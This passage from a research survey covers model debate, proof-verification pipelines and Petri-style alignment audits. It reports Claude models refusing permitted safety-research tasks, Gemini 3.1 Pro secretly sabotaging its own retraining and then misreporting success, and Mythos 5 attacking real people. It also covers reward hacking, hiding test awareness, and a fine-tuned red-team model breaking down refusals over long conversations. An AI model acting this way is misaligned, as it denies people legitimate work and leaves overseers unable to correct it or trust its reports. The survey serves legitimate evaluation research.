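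Sonnet judges' average accuracy barely changed after either debate or consultancy, but each average combined opposite changes among judges with true and false beliefs. After debate, those with a true belief became slightly more accurate, and those with a false belief slightly less. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those with a false one, as would happen if some of them simply deferred to the consultant.

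### Whether the 2026 results conflict

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate can help weaker model judges, while Carro and colleagues conclude that it mostly doesn't. Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks. A judge can trace a program on the critic's counterexample and see whether it fails. But a judge can't work out by reasoning what American aviation policy was fifty years ago, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had no tool that verified their sources, so the judges either knew the relevant facts or had to decide which account sounded more plausible.

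That makes the human judges similar to those in Khan and colleagues' experiment who couldn't read the story, because they lacked information and the debate supplied some. Most of the larger models started above 84% and had much less to learn. Carro and colleagues offer the same explanation, which also fits Khan and colleagues' model judge, which gained 28 points on stories it hadn't seen. Models can benefit from a debate when it gives them new information, although people still did better on those stories.

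The two conditions from the code and puzzle experiments fit part of this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knew far more about these subjects than the human judges, and only a little more than Gemini 3 Flash. The small open models had plenty to gain but may have been unable to evaluate what they read. However, Carro and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the debater was alone or record whether the judges checked anything. Elasky and colleagues also warn that their test doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

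GPT-5.2 and Sonnet fit the pattern less well. They started with almost the same accuracy and faced the same debater, but GPT-5.2's accuracy rose and Sonnet's fell. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been too close to the debater in ability to benefit, but by their own measure GPT-5.2 was just as close. The difference may come from how each model reads an argument, or it may partly be chance.

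The format could also matter. One of Carro and colleagues' debaters always had to defend a false statement, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct solution. A critic that can agree has less reason to invent a fault, which may explain why wrong rejections stayed rare in the successful pairs. Nobody has tried such a critic on the factual statements or asked people to judge the programs and puzzles. Questions about events after the models' training would also help, because the models would then have to rely on the debate as much as people do.

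## Cases from practice: competition proofs and model audits

People who pair models in practice usually want a result, such as a finished proof or a list of a new model's faults, and rarely rerun the system without the second model. So their cases can show what a pairing achieved and where it failed, but they seldom show how much the second model contributed.

### Five olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems a year for the best school-age mathematicians and requires a full proof of each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system in which one frozen model plays every role:

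1. The solver writes a proof. Its prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and tells it to report partial results if it can't finish.
2. The model reviews its own work and tries to improve it.
3. The verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, checks each step without trying to repair anything. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but the proof doesn't establish it.
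4. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and deletes mistaken objections.
5. The model revises the proof, which goes back to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof if it passes the verifier five times out of five. It drops a proof that keeps having critical errors or major gaps.

Huang and Yang ran this procedure repeatedly, hoping that each run would end in either a correct proof or an admission of failure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model, the system solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 olympiad. (The paper calls this about 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.)

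For comparison, the paper cites a test by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the most promising one for human graders to mark. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

The first version of the paper, in July 2025, covered only Gemini and used hints for two of the five problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. When Huang and Yang later removed the hints, they still got both proofs but used more compute. Grok-4 and GPT-5 solved all five problems without hints. Huang and Yang conclude that the hints only narrowed the search. That is plausible, but choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem, so two of the five original proofs were assisted.

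All three models failed on Problem 6, a tiling puzzle. Gemini found an easy solution with 4,048 tiles and then tried to prove that fewer would not work. Its proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, which is false because a tile can span several rows. A verifier can reject such a proof, but the solver still has to find a better idea.

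### How much the critic contributed

The large gap between the baselines and the full system could come from criticism, but the full system also gave the models more reasoning tokens. Gemini can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Step 2 gives it up to 32,768 more before the verifier has read anything, and Huang and Yang saw the proofs improve noticeably in that step.

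The system also had several chances at each problem. Huang and Yang write only that they ran it "some number of times", so we can't calculate a success rate per run from its five successes. A run takes seven calls to the model if its first revised draft passes every check, compared with the baseline's 32 solutions, but a run with many revisions could take dozens. Without a count of calls, we can't tell whether the system or the baseline used more computation.

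Better selection may also explain part of the gap. MathArena's baseline is stricter than the best-of-N rule used for attacks, because the model had to choose one of its 32 solutions and may not have picked a correct one. A useful experiment would keep the five checks but hide the verifier's comments from the solver, which would start again after each rejection. If that version did as well, the comments would add little beyond the verifier's value as a filter.

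Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's accuracy. In their experience, it seldom misses critical errors but sometimes objects to steps that a mathematician would consider obvious. Requiring a proof to pass five times lets fewer errors through but gives the verifier more chances to raise needless objections. Repeated checks don't help with errors that the model misses every time, and Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially bad at catching its own errors.

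The best evidence for Huang and Yang's system comes from a third-party test. MathArena ran their published code with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code's release. The system scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. The gain is therefore real, whereas older models did worse after revising their own answers. But the test measured the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

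### Later proof systems

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a model trained to verify proofs. For each hard problem, the model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then revises the 64 best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. This search solved the same five problems from the 2025 olympiad. Since neither system solved the sixth, the equal scores don't show that training the verifier was useless.

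*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes several other successors. Aletheia, which runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think, keeps separate generator, verifier and reviser roles and is now used for research-level mathematics. Nomos generates proofs in parallel, scores them and consolidates the results, without revising proofs in response to feedback. Its model had extra training, but its top results on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, show that a system can write excellent competition proofs without a critic's advice.

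Other systems replace the prompted critic with a formal proof checker. A model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows. This removes the risk of a lenient critic, but the proofs are long and hard for most mathematicians to read. *VERITAS* (2026) uses the Lean checker to guide two frozen models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

The *VERITAS* study is much better designed to measure the value of feedback. Every method begins with the same five attempts at each of 244 competition theorems, so later differences come from how each method uses the checker. Going from one attempt to five raised the share of theorems proved from 55.7% to 71.7% with one model and from 48.4% to 61.1% with the other. Those gains come from sampling alone, so a guided search has to beat the higher figures to show that guidance helped. After the first five attempts,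 *VERITAS* can try up to 60 more candidates, so a fully equal test would also give plain sampling those extra attempts.

### Auditing with Petri

A model audit looks for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, that may appear only in unusual situations. Building such a situation by hand takes a lot of work. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives most of that work to a frozen model:

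1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation and what to look for.
2. The auditor model invents the details. It writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and makes up the result whenever the target uses a tool, so if the target opens an inbox, the auditor writes the emails.
3. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

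Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The audits produced examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and help with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic made both Petri and Claude, but it called the scores provisional and later gave control of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

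One of the more informative results came from varying a single scenario, in which the target model worked for a fictional organisation and found evidence of wrongdoing in its files. Some models tried to report the organisation even when its supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They tried this much less often when the system prompt no longer encouraged them to act independently. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following a familiar kind of story. This result is more convincing than an overall score because the researchers changed one feature at a time.

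### What the audits found

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adapted it to test whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in the role of research assistant at an AI company. The judge flagged a few cases as sabotage, but human reviewers checked a sample of them and found only false alarms.

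In the audits, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 did often refuse to help with safety research, for example when the aim was to make models less likely to preserve themselves. The team wasn't mainly looking for these refusals. It also met two in its own work, which confirmed that they happened outside the simulation. In one, Sonnet declined to help format the descriptions of the test scenarios.

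The auditor, which was instructed to find misalignment, sometimes caused refusals by turning a harmless task into a suspicious one. For instance, it turned a task about improving mathematical ability into one about solving pupils' homework for them. Removing the instruction lowered Sonnet's refusal rate but slightly raised that of the early Opus 4.5.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming result. In one scenario, an AI company plans to train away a model's ability to report on its internal states. The target's earlier messages show that it objected and that the project lead overruled it. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the training data with zeros, so that training changed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted this only when questioned directly.

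Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, though most sometimes did so openly. The transcripts show that Gemini can behave this way in a simulation, but they are a poor basis for ranking models. The researchers developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so another model might have failed in a version tailored to it. The sample is also small, so a model that sabotages the work 10% of the time would show no sabotage in about 12% of 20-run tests.

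People thought of these scenarios, revised them and chose which transcripts to report. The auditor made it practical to try many versions, but nobody compared it with people playing the same role or with fixed scripts. Its contribution is therefore as uncertain as that of Huang and Yang's verifier.

### Scores that depend on the auditor

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much Petri's scores depend on what the auditor has read. Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, tested two targets for reward hacking, which here means cheating on a programming task that is impossible to do properly. Some auditors had a real codebase to draw on. Others could read transcripts of the target taking a related test, together with a summary of that test. These are the average scores from about 20 audits each, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more cheating:

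| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The same target, Grok 4.5, appears to cheat almost never in some audits and habitually in others. Even with nothing extra added, it scored 1.7 with one auditor and 4.8 with the other.

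Scores rose nearly as much when Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only the summary of the related test, so the transcripts themselves weren't the main reason for the rise. The auditors apparently learned what kind of task leads models to cheat, but little about the particular target. The effect disappeared when the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking, though the codebase still lowered the score in three of the four pairings. Neither resource had a consistent effect on flattery or on compliance with harmful requests.

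It isn't clear why the codebase reduced cheating. It may have restricted the auditor to less tempting scenarios, in which case the lower score understates the target's tendency to cheat. Or the target may behave better in a more realistic setting, in which case the lower score is more accurate. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before relying on a result.

### A fine-tuned auditor

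Petri's auditors may also be too polite to play a determined criminal. Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, fine-tuned Qwen3-235B to act as a malicious user and gave it tasks from American court cases. It could plan over many turns and change its approach after a refusal. Their comparison used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. The last column combines how often the target complied with a judge's rating of the help it gave and the scale of harm that could follow, up to 100:

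| Auditor | Target refused | Harm and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Petri with Qwen3-235B | 78.6% | 13.0 |
| Petri, with ANCHOR's tasks | 96.6% | 1.5 |
| Petri, with role-play instructions as well | 85.7% | 5.7 |
| Petri, with Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor as well | 82.6% | 12.9 |
| ANCHOR | 0% | 82.1 |

The difference is very large, but it doesn't measure the effect of training alone. ANCHOR also used its own strategies and tested Haiku inside Claude Code, the software that runs it as a coding agent. Song and Qi describe this as a live environment. The agent software was real, but for safety a model simulated the responses from email, databases and other outside applications, much as Petri's auditor does.

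In a smaller test, the full auditor succeeded on all ten tasks. Without the fine-tuned weights it succeeded on none, because the original model refused to write a harmful plan. With the weights but without the set of strategies, it succeeded on two. Training was therefore necessary to stop this model from refusing, but it may not have made the model much more skilful at attacking. OpenAI could isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red because its starting model didn't refuse to attack. Doing the same for ANCHOR would require a similar comparison with a frozen model that doesn't refuse.

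Persistence also mattered. Haiku refused every task when asked directly and 81% of them when the trained model rewrote the request for a single attempt. Its refusals fell to zero only in conversations that averaged nearly 20 auditor turns.

### Targets that notice the test

An audit is useful only if the target behaves as it would in real use, but many models recognise that the auditor has invented the scenario. In the AISI tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that it recognised fewer tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Opus 4.6 could identify tests 80% of the time but disclosed suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions.

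Anthropic has also looked for suspicion in the model's internal states. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

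Some clues that a scenario is a test come from careless simulation, such as a tool that returns implausible results, and a better auditor can avoid them. Others come from the task itself, since few real users give an assistant a chance to sabotage its own replacement. Souly and colleagues built a more realistic version of Petri. Their models could barely distinguish its ordinary coding sessions from real ones, but still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests.

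Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more believable seed instructions and a model that asks the auditor to rewrite unrealistic messages. These changes cut mentions of testing by a median of 47.3% among Claude models. As a side effect, the auditor hid opportunities for misbehaviour among routine material. Some targets then looked less inclined to act on their own initiative because they missed these opportunities.

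Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, gave the auditor a critic. Before each of the auditor's actions, a copy of the target explains what makes the draft look like a test, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the more realistic version. They then asked the target which of two transcripts was more realistic, the audit or a real conversation. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half of the time:

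| Target | Picked the ordinary audit | Picked the audit with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Unlike most cases from practice, this one includes a test of the critic's contribution. With Sonnet as the target, generating more drafts and choosing among them barely improved realism, while repeated criticism and revision improved it substantially. The researchers also compared the critic with longer audits that had more branches and used a similar amount of computation. The worst branch contained more troubling behaviour than the audits with a critic, but even the most realistic branch was less convincing. An auditor looking for as many failures as possible might therefore prefer more branches, while one worried about targets that behave well only during tests might prefer the critic.

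The critic sometimes steers an audit away from its purpose, especially when the critic is GPT-5.5, and the audits are still far from realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes a more direct approach by starting each audit from a recorded coding session, so the auditor no longer has to invent the whole situation.

A target's suspicion that it is in a simulation is not a good reason to dismiss what it does. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its victims were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real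 people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.
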